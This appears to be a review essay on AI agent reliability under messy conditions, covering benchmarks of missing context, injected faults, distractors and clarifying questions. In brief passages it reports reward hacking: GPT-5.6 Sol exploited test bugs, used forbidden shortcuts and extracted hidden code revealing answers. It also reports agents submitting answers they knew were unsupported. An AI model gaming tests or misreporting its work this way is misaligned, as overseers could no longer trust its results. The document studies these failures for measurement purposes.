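Repeated failed actions almost disappeared, while early submissions rose from a quarter of failures to half. Agents that submitted early had often not looked at all the code or information they needed, so these failures overlap with failures to recover missing context.

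A failure type's share of all failures can rise because other types become less common. On the main group of software tasks, GPT-4 failed about 70% of the time and o1 about 46%. Multiplying these rates by the shares gives a rough rate for each failure type per attempt. Repeated actions fell from about 27% of attempts to 3%. Early submission went from 18% to 23%, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few transcripts. METR's researchers caution that o1's failures came from harder tasks, and o1 also ran on a different scaffold.

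The transcripts include examples of the problem. In one task, the instructions pointed agents to a local file documenting the programming interface they needed, but agents typically guessed at the commands and opened the file only after an error. In another, they had to read a file with an unknown text encoding. Even the best models tried one encoding after another, and none ran the standard command that identifies it.

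Those models are now old. *WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine more recent or smaller models on 1,600 office tasks in seven languages. Each task came with a folder that included 15 to 20 distractors, such as outdated versions of the right file or files with similar names. An agent got full credit only if it completed the task and left every unrelated file unchanged.

The table shows five of the nine models. The last column, calculated from the published scores, is the share of completed tasks that the agent spoiled by changing something else.

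| Model | Completed the task | Completed it and changed nothing else | Completed tasks spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 49.2% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 60.0% | 48.8% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 51.7% | 38.6% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.9% | 24.1% | 41% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 21.5% | 10.8% | 50% |

Unwanted changes cost the strongest and weakest models almost the same number of points, 10.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.7 for EuroLLM. But these changes spoiled only a sixth of the tasks Gemini completed, compared with half of those EuroLLM completed. The share of tasks left uncompleted fell less steeply, from 78.5% for EuroLLM to 40.7% for Gemini. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, successive generations from one developer, the share of completed tasks that were spoiled fell by about a quarter, and the share left uncompleted fell by about a sixth.

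In this test, stronger models improved at least as quickly at avoiding changes outside the task as at the task itself, which is more encouraging than the parallel trends METR found for more and less messy tasks. The comparison is imperfect because picking the wrong file can also make an agent fail the task, and because this test mixes large and small models, whereas METR tracked frontier models over time.

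Ranaldi and colleagues also found that the weakest models often ran out of steps, which caused 43% of EuroLLM's failures. Stronger models usually finished, and their most common failure was a wrong result. Raising the limit from 30 steps to 50 improved scores by less than two points for every model tested.

In a manual check of 400 failed runs, about a quarter of the failures came from agents editing a file that resembled the right one, such as last year's budget instead of this year's. This is similar to the stale policy file in the refund example. Another 14% came from agents that stopped partway through the task. The published breakdown is by language, not by model, so it doesn't show which mistakes the stronger models no longer made.

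### Newer models and almost no signal

A 2026 reanalysis of METR's tasks looked for properties that make a task unusually easy or hard for newer models. GPT-5.4 explored each task's environment and graded the task on about 25 factors, most of them yes-or-no questions. These included whether the agent could easily check its score, undo mistakes, and get useful feedback, and whether the task resembled common training material. The analysis compared these grades with how much better or worse agents did than their time-horizon curves predicted, averaged over two Claude models (Opus 4.5 and 4.6) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex).

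The three factors chosen in advance as the most promising had small effects, one of them in the wrong direction. In a wider set of factors, only whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew reached statistical significance, and it did so barely, on one of three measures.

The author still believes that agents are much better at some kinds of work than others, and mostly blames the data and the method for the reanalysis's results. METR's tasks may not vary enough, since nearly all are software tasks that a program can grade. Some of the definitions were vague, a model did the grading, and the author checked only a sample of its grades. Yes-or-no answers lose detail, human times are imprecise, and agents that cheat score zero even on tasks they might have been able to do honestly. Several properties could also matter together in ways that testing them one at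 a time would miss.

The reanalysis does not establish that messiness no longer matters to newer models, because its confidence intervals were wide and it did not repeat METR's 16-factor score. The result fits METR's warning that its factors might predict less well for later models, but noisy measurements could also have hidden an unchanged penalty. The result also can't show a trend, because it averages four models of similar age.

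### A suite the models have outgrown

METR later expanded its suite to 228 tasks. It reports that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023 on the new suite, compared with 165 days on the old one. It attributes the difference mainly to the change in tasks, since the new ones probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people have completed timed runs for only five of them.

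To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it can do. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May 2026, METR has marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

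Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden shortcuts. In one case it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimates the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if runs with cheating count as failures, 71 hours if METR discards them, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR does not consider any of these estimates a sound measurement.

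The growth rate has been more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the normal difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

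None of this solves the problem of task choice, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) identifies as the largest source of uncertainty. Because there are so few long tasks, a model's horizon depends partly on whether the tasks at a given length happen to be messy. Grading by program also introduces bias, because developers can train a model on almost any task that a program can grade. A METR researcher points out that this makes it hard to build such tests without overestimating performance on real work.

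METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) called their report on it *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, which sums up both of its themes. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

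Unclear success criteria are one of the main forms of messiness, so these results suggest that a gap remains for recent models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, similarly found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on real tasks from its own office. Both findings concern the level of performance, so they don't show whether the gap is shrinking.

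Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is growing, because the length of real research tasks that agents can handle inside OpenAI has increased more slowly than forecast. But Naam compares real work with extrapolations of the benchmark trend. To tell whether messiness holds agents back more than before, researchers would need scores for the same recent models on clean and messy tasks of similar length, like those METR had for models from 2023 to 2025.

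## Experiments that add faults and false information

METR's messier tasks differed from its cleaner ones in many ways at once, so comparing them can't prove that the messiness caused the extra failures. Scoring an agent on the same tasks with and without an added disturbance can give stronger evidence. The model, scaffold and goal stay the same, so a consistent gap between the two scores must come from the disturbance.

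Comparing clean and disturbed runs requires many tasks or many repeats, because agents often fail on a second attempt at a task they have just solved. Researchers also usually keep every disturbed task solvable, either by leaving the correct figure in another document or by having a simulated user supply it if the agent asks. In the earlier formula for missing context, r could then reach 1, and a perfect agent would lose nothing. These experiments therefore measure how well agents cope with problems they could overcome, but not how many real tasks depend on a fact that is out of reach.

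### Twelve disturbances

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers professional work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon covers long jobs that run across several software applications. In each disturbed run, they changed one of four things: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from an earlier conversation, or the descriptions of the agent's tools. Each change removed information the task needed, added irrelevant material, or introduced an error. Applying all 12 combinations to the 25 tasks gave 300 disturbed runs per model on each benchmark.

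Changes to a coding task might include deleting an error report from the earlier conversation, leaving an obsolete review procedure beside the current one, or spelling a tool's name with a hyphen instead of an underscore. A language model wrote the changes, with instructions to make them look natural. A second model checked that each task still had the same answer and at least one way to reach it.

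The errors were mild: misspelled names, references to the wrong document, or incorrect descriptions of a tool. The experiment's rules did not allow changes to amounts or dates, which excluded errors like the outdated 20% fee in the shop's old policy file.

Even so, all ten models did worse on both benchmarks. On average, they lost 21.8% of their clean score on the professional tasks and 26.4% on the software tasks.

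Among the five models with detailed scores for both benchmarks, the most damaging disturbance depended on the type of work. On the software tasks, deleting details from the user's request did by far the most damage. On the professional tasks, the damage was more even. Errors in the procedures did slightly more damage than any other disturbance, though on average irrelevant material hurt more than missing or incorrect information.

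In one failed run, the agent could easily have filled the gap in its information. It had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add. The buyer's shares traded at 17.1 times its annual operating earnings, and it was paying 4.5 times earnings for a company that earned $466 million. The right answer is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or about $5,872 million. Xu and colleagues had deleted the 17.1 from the notes carried over from an earlier conversation, but it still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent had. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings figure, multiplied it by 4.5 and reported $2,097 million, which is the purchase price. The request mentioned the buyer's multiples, but the agent dismissed that as irrelevant.

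Irrelevant data can also make agents fail. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 runs by three open models on file and database tasks, some of which included decoy files or tables, and found that distraction by irrelevant data was one of four recurring patterns of failure. Model size was a poor predictor of success. On some tasks Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, did only slightly better than Granite 4 Small, with 32 billion. DeepSeek V3.1 was the most reliable of the three, and Roig credits extra reinforcement learning, since the earlier DeepSeek V3 has the same architecture and scored lower. These are old models running without extended reasoning, but the DeepSeek comparison is a hint that training can reduce this weakness.

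### General capability is a weak guide

The ten models in AgentPerturb differ widely in general ability, which Xu and colleagues measured with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of general tests. The table lists the models by that index, and "Loss" is relative degradation.

| Model | Index | Professional tasks, clean score | Loss | Software tasks, clean score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
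| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 81.0 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 85.5 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 12.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 60 | 40.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 28.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 64.0 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 84.0 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 72.0 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 88.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 23.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 45 | 68.0 | 14.1% | 24.0 | 31.7% |
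| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 64.0 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 48.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 56.0 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 22.1% |

More capable models tended to lose less, but the link was weak. The rank correlation, calculated from these figures, is about 0.3 on the professional tasks and 0.4 on the software tasks, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order by capability and robustness. Neither correlation is statistically significant. With only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant by the usual test, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

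Comparing the three most capable models with the other seven suggests a stronger link between capability and robustness than the correlation does. The top three lost an average of 8% on the professional tasks, against 27% for the others, and 17% on the software tasks, against 35%. On clean software tasks, the top three failed 67% of the time and the others 78%. The top three's advantage was therefore proportionally larger in coping with disturbance than on clean tasks, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if capability reduced only step errors. However, the top group is very small, and the comparison is a snapshot of models from different developers.

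The two DeepSeek models are the best evidence against relying on general scores. They differ by one point on the index, and V4-Flash scored higher on the clean professional tasks, 88.0 to 84.0. When Xu and colleagues disturbed those tasks, V4-Pro lost 4.4% of its score and V4-Flash lost 46.6%. V4-Pro may have had an advantage because it also chose which disturbances to apply. On the software tasks, though, the two lost almost the same share, so V4-Flash isn't always the more fragile of the two. Across all ten models, the ranking on one benchmark barely predicted the ranking on the other.

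Kimi K3 had the smallest loss in the table, 2.5%, but its clean score on the professional tasks was only 40.0, compared with 68.0 for its predecessor. Its perturbed score of 39.0 was the third lowest, so choosing it for its robustness would give worse results than choosing most of the models that lost more.

Twenty-five tasks is a small sample, and each agent tried each version only once. Hunyuan-3-High solved four of the clean software tasks, and its loss was 48%. If it had solved three, the loss would have been 31%, and with five it would have been 59%. The same problem affects comparisons between model generations. GLM-5.2 lost much more than GLM-5.1 on the software tasks and much less on the professional ones, while Kimi K3 lost less than Kimi K2.6 on both. I wouldn't read a trend into these four comparisons.

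### Thirty failures without a warning

Xu and colleagues also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed the disturbed version of a task after solving the clean one. In 27, it never noted that any value or conclusion might be wrong, and in two it expressed a passing doubt. In the remaining run, it identified a problem, decided it could not finish, and stopped without asking the user or rechecking the source. It never raised the possibility that someone had altered an instruction, a document or a tool's reply.

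The most common mistake, made in 13 runs, was accepting a corrupted value and carrying it through to the final answer. In other runs, the agent invented an identifier, left out a requirement, wrote faulty code, or reached the opposite judgement to the one the evidence supported.

These failures are a concern for users because they look like normal work. But the audit can't show how often agents notice a problem, because a run in which V4-Flash spotted a bad value and recovered would have counted as a success and been excluded from the sample. Some of the 30 failures may also be due to chance, since each pair had only one clean run and one disturbed run.

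The audit also doesn't explain the model's large loss on the professional tasks. Only ten of the 30 runs came from that benchmark. Ten complete failures in 300 runs would lower the average score by about 3 points, but the score fell by 41. The rest of the drop presumably comes from runs that earned partial credit, which a count of complete failures leaves out.

### Errors that announce themselves

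In 2025, agents coped badly even when an error message explained the problem. For *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) built a library of 4,450 functions for querying databases and 830 questions, each with at least two separate routes to the answer. When an agent called a function on its first route, it received a message that the function was unavailable and that it should try another. GPT-4o lost 36.5% of its accuracy, the smallest loss among the five main models, and Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 lost 44.9%. Larger models from the same family answered more questions correctly, but they also lost accuracy when functions failed, and the study found no sign that they were more resilient.

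More than half of the failures happened because the right function never appeared in the agent's search results, so reading the message was probably not the hard part. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 just three functions, all of them relevant, disabling one did little harm. The models struggled when they had to find an alternative in a library of thousands of functions.

Many real errors are easier to handle than this, because trying again fixes them. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 382 tasks based on 100 professional scenarios, such as emergency department triage and customs declaration processing. Few of these jobs have a public test system, so a language model simulated the environment and generated the tools' replies. In one set of runs, the simulator returned timeouts and server errors, by default in two episodes of two calls each, after which the tool worked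 again. The average completion rate across nine models fell from 67.5% to 62.6%, a relative drop of 7%.

Persistence explains much of the difference between models. In a task about bus schedules, Claude Opus 4.6 hit four errors, retried each time and finished the job. Kimi K2.5 hit one server error on its second call and stopped, leaving three of the four required actions undone.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found even less damage. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 165 questions of GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. In one test they injected faults into tool calls, and in another they changed the format of the data, such as a flight's departure time from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM" or the field name "flight_number" to "flightNumber". Their robustness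 score is the success rate under these changes divided by the success rate without them, so 1 means no loss. In both tests, most models scored close to 1 on τ-bench and high on GAIA.

Losses from announced errors fell from about 40% to almost nothing across these tests. Better models probably contributed, but the tests are too different to say how much. Wang and colleagues' agents had to find a new plan, while those in OccuBench only had to keep trying.

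### Data that looks complete

Hu and colleagues also ran their tasks with silent faults. The tool returned an empty field, an old value or a list missing most of its entries, and nothing in the reply marked it as faulty. The agent could still fix the problem by calling the tool again after the fault had passed, but it first had to notice the fault. Average completion fell to 53.4%, a relative drop of 21%, which is about three times the drop caused by announced errors.

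The table shows what each model lost, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Clean completion | Loss from announced errors | Loss from silent faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 5% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | None | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 5% | 25% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.9% | 13% | 26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6% | 14% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.4% | 2% | 30% |
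| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1% | 22% | 37% |
| GLM-5 | 62.6% | 5% | 16% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9% | 2% | 13% |

Silent faults did more harm to every model. The difference was clearest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which lost little to timeouts but nearly a third of its score to incomplete data. Mixing the two kinds of fault lowered the average score to 54.4%, slightly higher than the average with silent faults alone.

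A model's score on clean tasks again predicts little about how much silent faults affect it. The two best models on clean tasks were among the least affected, but so was MiniMax M2.7, which had the lowest clean score. Hu and colleagues compared three generations of Claude Opus, from Opus 4 at 61.3% to Opus 4.6 at 71.5%, but only on clean tasks, so we don't know whether silent faults would lower the older models' scores more.

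An agent can detect a fault and still handle it badly. In one task, an agent had to decide whether the income from a block of 15 flats was at least 1.20 times its debt payments. The tool returned records for only two flats. Claude Opus 4.6 detected that 13 were missing, repeated the request, received all 15, and correctly calculated a ratio of 1.19, just below the threshold. Kimi K2.5 also repeated the request, but the fault was still active and the tool returned the same two records. Kimi then treated the other 13 flats as similar to those two, calculated 1.72, and passed a property that should have failed. Timing helped Opus, because the fault had ended by its second request. But Kimi had also detected that it had only two records, and it could have tried a third time or reported the gap in its answer.

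A smaller result in AgentPerturb follows the same pattern. Hunyuan-3-High's success rate fell by about 5 points when Xu and colleagues removed a tool from its list, by about 4 when they added a fake tool, and by 21 when they rewrote a real tool's description so that it was false. In one case, they wrote that a file reader could open only certain types of file. A missing tool is easy to notice and a call to a fake one fails, but a tool with a false description still runs and produces no error. Each group had only around 20 runs on different tasks, so the exact sizes of these drops mean little.

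Success rates also leave out the extra tokens that agents use to recover. Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average when something was wrong. The median hardly changed, so the increase comes from a few very long runs, some of which were stuck in loops of repeated guesses. These runs would cost more for a company that pays by the token, even though they succeeded.

The faults that Rabanser and colleagues injected explain most of the apparent conflict between these findings and the near-perfect robustness scores they report. Ninety percent were timeouts, server errors, rate limits and lost connections, which are easy to recognize as failures. Only 10% were truncated, malformed or empty replies. According to their published pseudocode, the test software retried a failing call up to three times before passing the fault on to the agent, and the retries had a 30%, 50% and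 then 70% chance of success. At those rates, only about a tenth of the faults would have reached the agent, affecting 2% of all calls. A truncated, malformed or empty reply would have reached it about once in 500 calls. The high scores are therefore good evidence that agents can handle occasional, obvious breakdowns, but almost no evidence about how they handle plausible but incomplete data.

A scaffold can also retry on its own. It could turn some silent faults into announced ones, for instance by adding a warning when the number of records returned differs from the number expected. Xu and colleagues ran every model on Codex CLI, OpenAI's software for coding agents, while Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold per benchmark. Starace's comparison on GAIA showed that changing the scaffold can change a strong model's score substantially. Some of a model's apparent robustness may therefore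 come from a good match with its scaffold.

All these faults are artificial, and the researchers choose how many to add. With a mixture of announced and silent faults, Opus 4.6 completed 71.5% of OccuBench's tasks when there was one fault episode per task and 60.2% when there were four. A relative degradation of 21% therefore doesn't estimate what a business would lose, because nobody has established how often real tools drop half a list. Real faults can also last longer. An out-of-date policy file is still out of date the third time the agent opens it, so OccuBench's silent faults are too easy in this respect.

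Using a language model to simulate the environment can introduce mistakes. When Hu and colleagues replaced their usual simulator with GPT-5.2, average completion across eight agents dropped from 67.9% to 29.3% on tasks that were meant to have no faults. GPT-5.2 had invented empty rooms in an emergency department and left the only suitable specialist off a staff list. With Qwen 3.5 Plus as the simulator, the average was 63.4% and the agents ranked in mostly the same order as in the original runs. The comparison between kinds of fault is therefore probably sound, but the clean runs may contain some unplanned silent faults.

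### Rewording and wallpaper

Some disturbances change the wording of an instruction without removing information or adding anything false. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction as a hurried person might type it, with abbreviations, fragments and typos. A formal question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands might become "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls", which a person would answer the same way.

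Results varied much more between models on this test than on the tests with faults or format changes. Most frontier models held up well on τ-bench, but the performance of several dropped considerably on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misreading is less likely to lead to further errors in τ-bench's airline tasks because only a few sequences of actions make sense. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can lead the agent to run a different web search, which then affects every later step. The newest models showed modest improvement.

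It is odd that an agent can cope with a server failure but do worse on a casually worded question. One possible explanation is that some rewordings slightly changed the meaning. GPT-4o was instructed to preserve every detail, but the automatic filter caught only leftover formatting and very short texts. If a rewording dropped a qualification, the test would have measured how the agent handled missing context.

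Agents that operate a desktop through screenshots face a visual version of this problem. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) changed a Linux desktop's wallpaper, cursor size, icons, time zone and dock position, none of which should affect the work. They compared three runs of each task on an unchanged desktop with three runs of which two used altered desktops.

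| Model | Solved in all three runs, unchanged | Solved in all three runs, two altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 35.5% |

Only Claude's drop was statistically significant. Claude was also the best of the three, but this is weak evidence that stronger models are more fragile. GPT-5 lost nearly as much in proportion, and Kimi reliably solved so few tasks to begin with that its score had little room to fall. Claude's average success rate fell less, from 70.2% to 67.5%. The cosmetic changes mostly turned tasks that Claude always solved into tasks that it usually solved.

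Even on the unchanged desktop, Claude succeeded in 70.2% of runs but solved only 61.2% of tasks in all three attempts. Some failures under disturbance are probably due to this ordinary inconsistency, where a trivial change can alter the outcome. If so, they are more like step errors than effects of a messy environment, and a model that makes fewer step errors should have fewer of them.

### Would enough capability make this redundant?

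Rabanser and colleagues calculated an overall reliability score from their robustness tests and from measures of how consistently agents behave and how well they predict their own success. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but the reliability score rose only a little, and barely changed on GAIA. Robustness on GAIA was one of the few components that clearly improved.

Reliability needs separate attention as long as agents make mistakes, because two agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. A shop whose agent always fails the same kind of refund can send those to a person, but if the agent fails a different tenth of its refunds every day, someone has to check them all. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always succeeded would be reliable, since it would be consistent by definition and could be certain of success and be right. They compare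 it to a classifier that never makes a mistake, which cannot be unfair to any group. But current agents are far from perfect, and Rabanser and colleagues expect agents to keep failing some tasks because researchers will build harder benchmarks as models improve.

I find half of this reply convincing. The distinction between predictable and unpredictable failures matters a great deal to anyone supervising an agent. The point about harder benchmarks is weaker, because a shop's refunds don't get harder to process when researchers make harder tests. An agent might well become nearly perfect at a fixed set of routine tasks.

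However, the reply concedes too much about robustness. A model with a perfect score on clean tasks could still fail when a tool returns only two of 15 records. Of the ten models tested on AgentPerturb's professional tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score on the clean versions and lost the largest share of its score on the perturbed ones. The objection would hold if capability included the ability to handle bad data, since enough capability would then solve the problem. But we could no longer use general test scores to judge how capable a model is.

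## Experiments that withhold or supply context

In AgentPerturb, deleting details from the user's request hurt performance on software tasks more than any other disturbance. An agent needs several abilities to cope with a missing fact, and the overall score does not show which of them failed.

Suppose the shop's agent has to refund the hotel but doesn't know about the waiver. It first has to notice that a regular customer might have special terms. It can then look for them in old refunds or the account folder. If it finds nothing, it has to ask the manager a question he can answer, such as whether the hotel pays the restocking fee. Finally, it has to apply the answer when it calculates the refund. An agent may be good at one of these four steps and bad at the next.

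### Deleting details and letting agents ask

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took tasks from three existing benchmarks and had a language model delete one or two details from each, such as the file to use, the threshold for a filter or the recipient of a report. In some runs the agent had to work from the remaining instructions. In others it could question a simulated user, a language model that had the original instructions and would discuss only the deleted parts.

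The table covers 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that requires agents to choose among many software tools. Each score is the percentage of tasks that a model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | All details | Details deleted | Deleted, but agent may ask | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97% |
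| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50% |

Three models had perfect scores because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that those models had already solved. They also chose half of the altered tasks because agents had failed every trial without the deleted detail. So the size of the drop mostly reflects how they built the test, and the differences between models are more informative. Without a user to ask, all five models lost between 53% and 58% of their full score, so none was much better than the others at guessing the missing detail. When they could ask, Gemini 3 Flash asked least and recovered least. GPT-5.2 asked in nearly every run but gained no more than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which asked in about three quarters of its runs.

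Guessing worked better on bug fixes from SWE-Bench Pro, where models can often infer deleted details from the surrounding code. With details missing and no user to ask, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of these tasks, the most of the four models tested. When it could ask, it did so in only 11% of runs, and its score did not improve. GPT-5.2 solved 69% without a user, but when it could ask, it did so in 81% of runs, which raised its score to 91%.

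### Noticing the gap

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested separately whether agents notice that information is missing. GPT-4o condensed 500 real software issues, removing most of the code snippets and error messages. An agent received either the original issue or the condensed one, without being told which, and could question a simulated user. A neutral prompt said the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and a stronger one said asking was critical to success. The table shows how often each model asked, calculated from the published error rates.

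| Model | Neutral prompt, details missing | Neutral prompt, nothing missing | Strong prompt, details missing | Strong prompt, nothing missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |

A good agent asks questions often when details are missing and rarely when they aren't. Llama asked about equally often in both cases, so its questions aren't evidence that it noticed missing details. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, even though it fixes well-described issues about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, so an agent can be good at the task and still be poor at noticing what's missing.

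With the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed 81% of the gaps, while the newer Sonnet 4 missed 44%. Other figures from Vijayvargiya and colleagues show that failures on the original issues fell from about 50% to about 31% between the two models. So for this pair, noticing gaps improved at least as much as resolving the original issues. However, this is only one pair of old models, and Sonnet 4 had 100 turns to finish an issue while Sonnet 3.5 had 30. With the strong prompt, Sonnet 4 missed slightly more gaps than Sonnet 3.5, though it asked far fewer needless questions.

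Many real gaps in context appear only once work is under way, whereas a condensed issue looks vague from the start. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 software and database tasks built around such gaps. Annotators removed, blurred or contradicted three to five facts in each task. One database task is to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of quick, and an agent sees the problem only when it finds that the data has no such category. In a check on the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 61% of the missing facts when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the text of the task.

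The next table shows the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts and the share of missing facts the agent obtained by asking.

| Model | Database tasks, all facts | May ask | Facts obtained | Software tasks, all facts | May ask | Facts obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14% | 67.3 | 2.0 | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 23% | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27% |
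| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59% | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61% | 69.1 | 9.4 | 35% |

Much of the fall from 90.7 to 39.3 comes from the rule that an agent must obtain every missing fact to pass. If Opus has a 61% chance of obtaining each fact, independently, it would get all four in a typical task 14% of the time, and would do so at least once in three attempts 36% of the time, which is close to its actual score. Tasks with one missing fact would have produced a much smaller drop. The share of facts obtained is therefore a better guide than the score to how well agents cope.

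By that measure, GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.3-Codex by 9 points on database tasks and by 3 or 4 points on software tasks, even though the two scored the same when given all the facts, so a model can be better at seeking help without being better at the task. The failures also varied by developer. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without suspecting that they were missing information. Claude often suspected it. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

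Models have improved a lot since the April paper, in which the best model averaged 24% on tasks solved and 44 on the paper's combined score for finding gaps and asking relevant questions. On Scale Labs' HiL-Bench leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra scores 65 and the leading model, Muse Wonder 1.0, scores 80, both far higher than either April figure.

Some of that progress may come from training aimed at this skill. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 120 tasks. They added 0.3 to its reward for each question about a real gap, subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and gave a further reward at the end for the share of gaps found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more held-out tasks. Training on database tasks also improved results on software tasks, and vice versa. So a developer can teach an agent to notice gaps without waiting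 for a generally stronger model, and models with similar general scores may continue to differ widely in this skill.

### Searching before asking

Agents don't need to ask for a fact that they can find. In a second part of Ambig-SWE, every agent had to question the user, who also knew which files needed changing. The agent could also find those files by searching the code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 fixed 60% of issues when it asked for the file locations and 38% when it didn't. For Sonnet 4 the figures were 67% and 61%. The smaller gap suggests that the newer model was better at finding the right files unaided, which is also how Vijayvargiya and colleagues explain it. However, the agents chose when to ask for locations, so the issues in the two groups may have differed. When Sonnet 4 had no user to consult, it also explored the code extensively and tried several solutions.

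OpenAI ran a similar experiment on office work in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a set of tasks written by professionals, with experts comparing the results against human work. For one version, the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing directions to the right data within the attached files, advice on how to approach the problem, and details of the expected format. GPT-5 could not ask anyone for the missing information. Experts judged its work worse than with the full prompts, and it had particular trouble working out the context.

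A more persistent agent could have found the location of the data by reading all the attachments. But it couldn't have learned a client's preferred layout if no file mentioned it, and an expert might mark down a sensible report for not using that layout. The experiment combines both kinds of loss. It also tested only one model, so it shows that context matters for this kind of work but not whether newer models depend on it less.

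Agents can also fail because they don't know a particular website or application. *LiveAgentBench* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 374 tasks based on questions that people had posted online, most of them in Chinese. The best agent, Manus, solved 35% and people solved 69%. Li and colleagues blame unstable tools and unfamiliarity with particular sites. In one failed run, the agent reached an unfamiliar site but couldn't find the page with the data. Sites are laid out so differently that practice on one may not help much on another.

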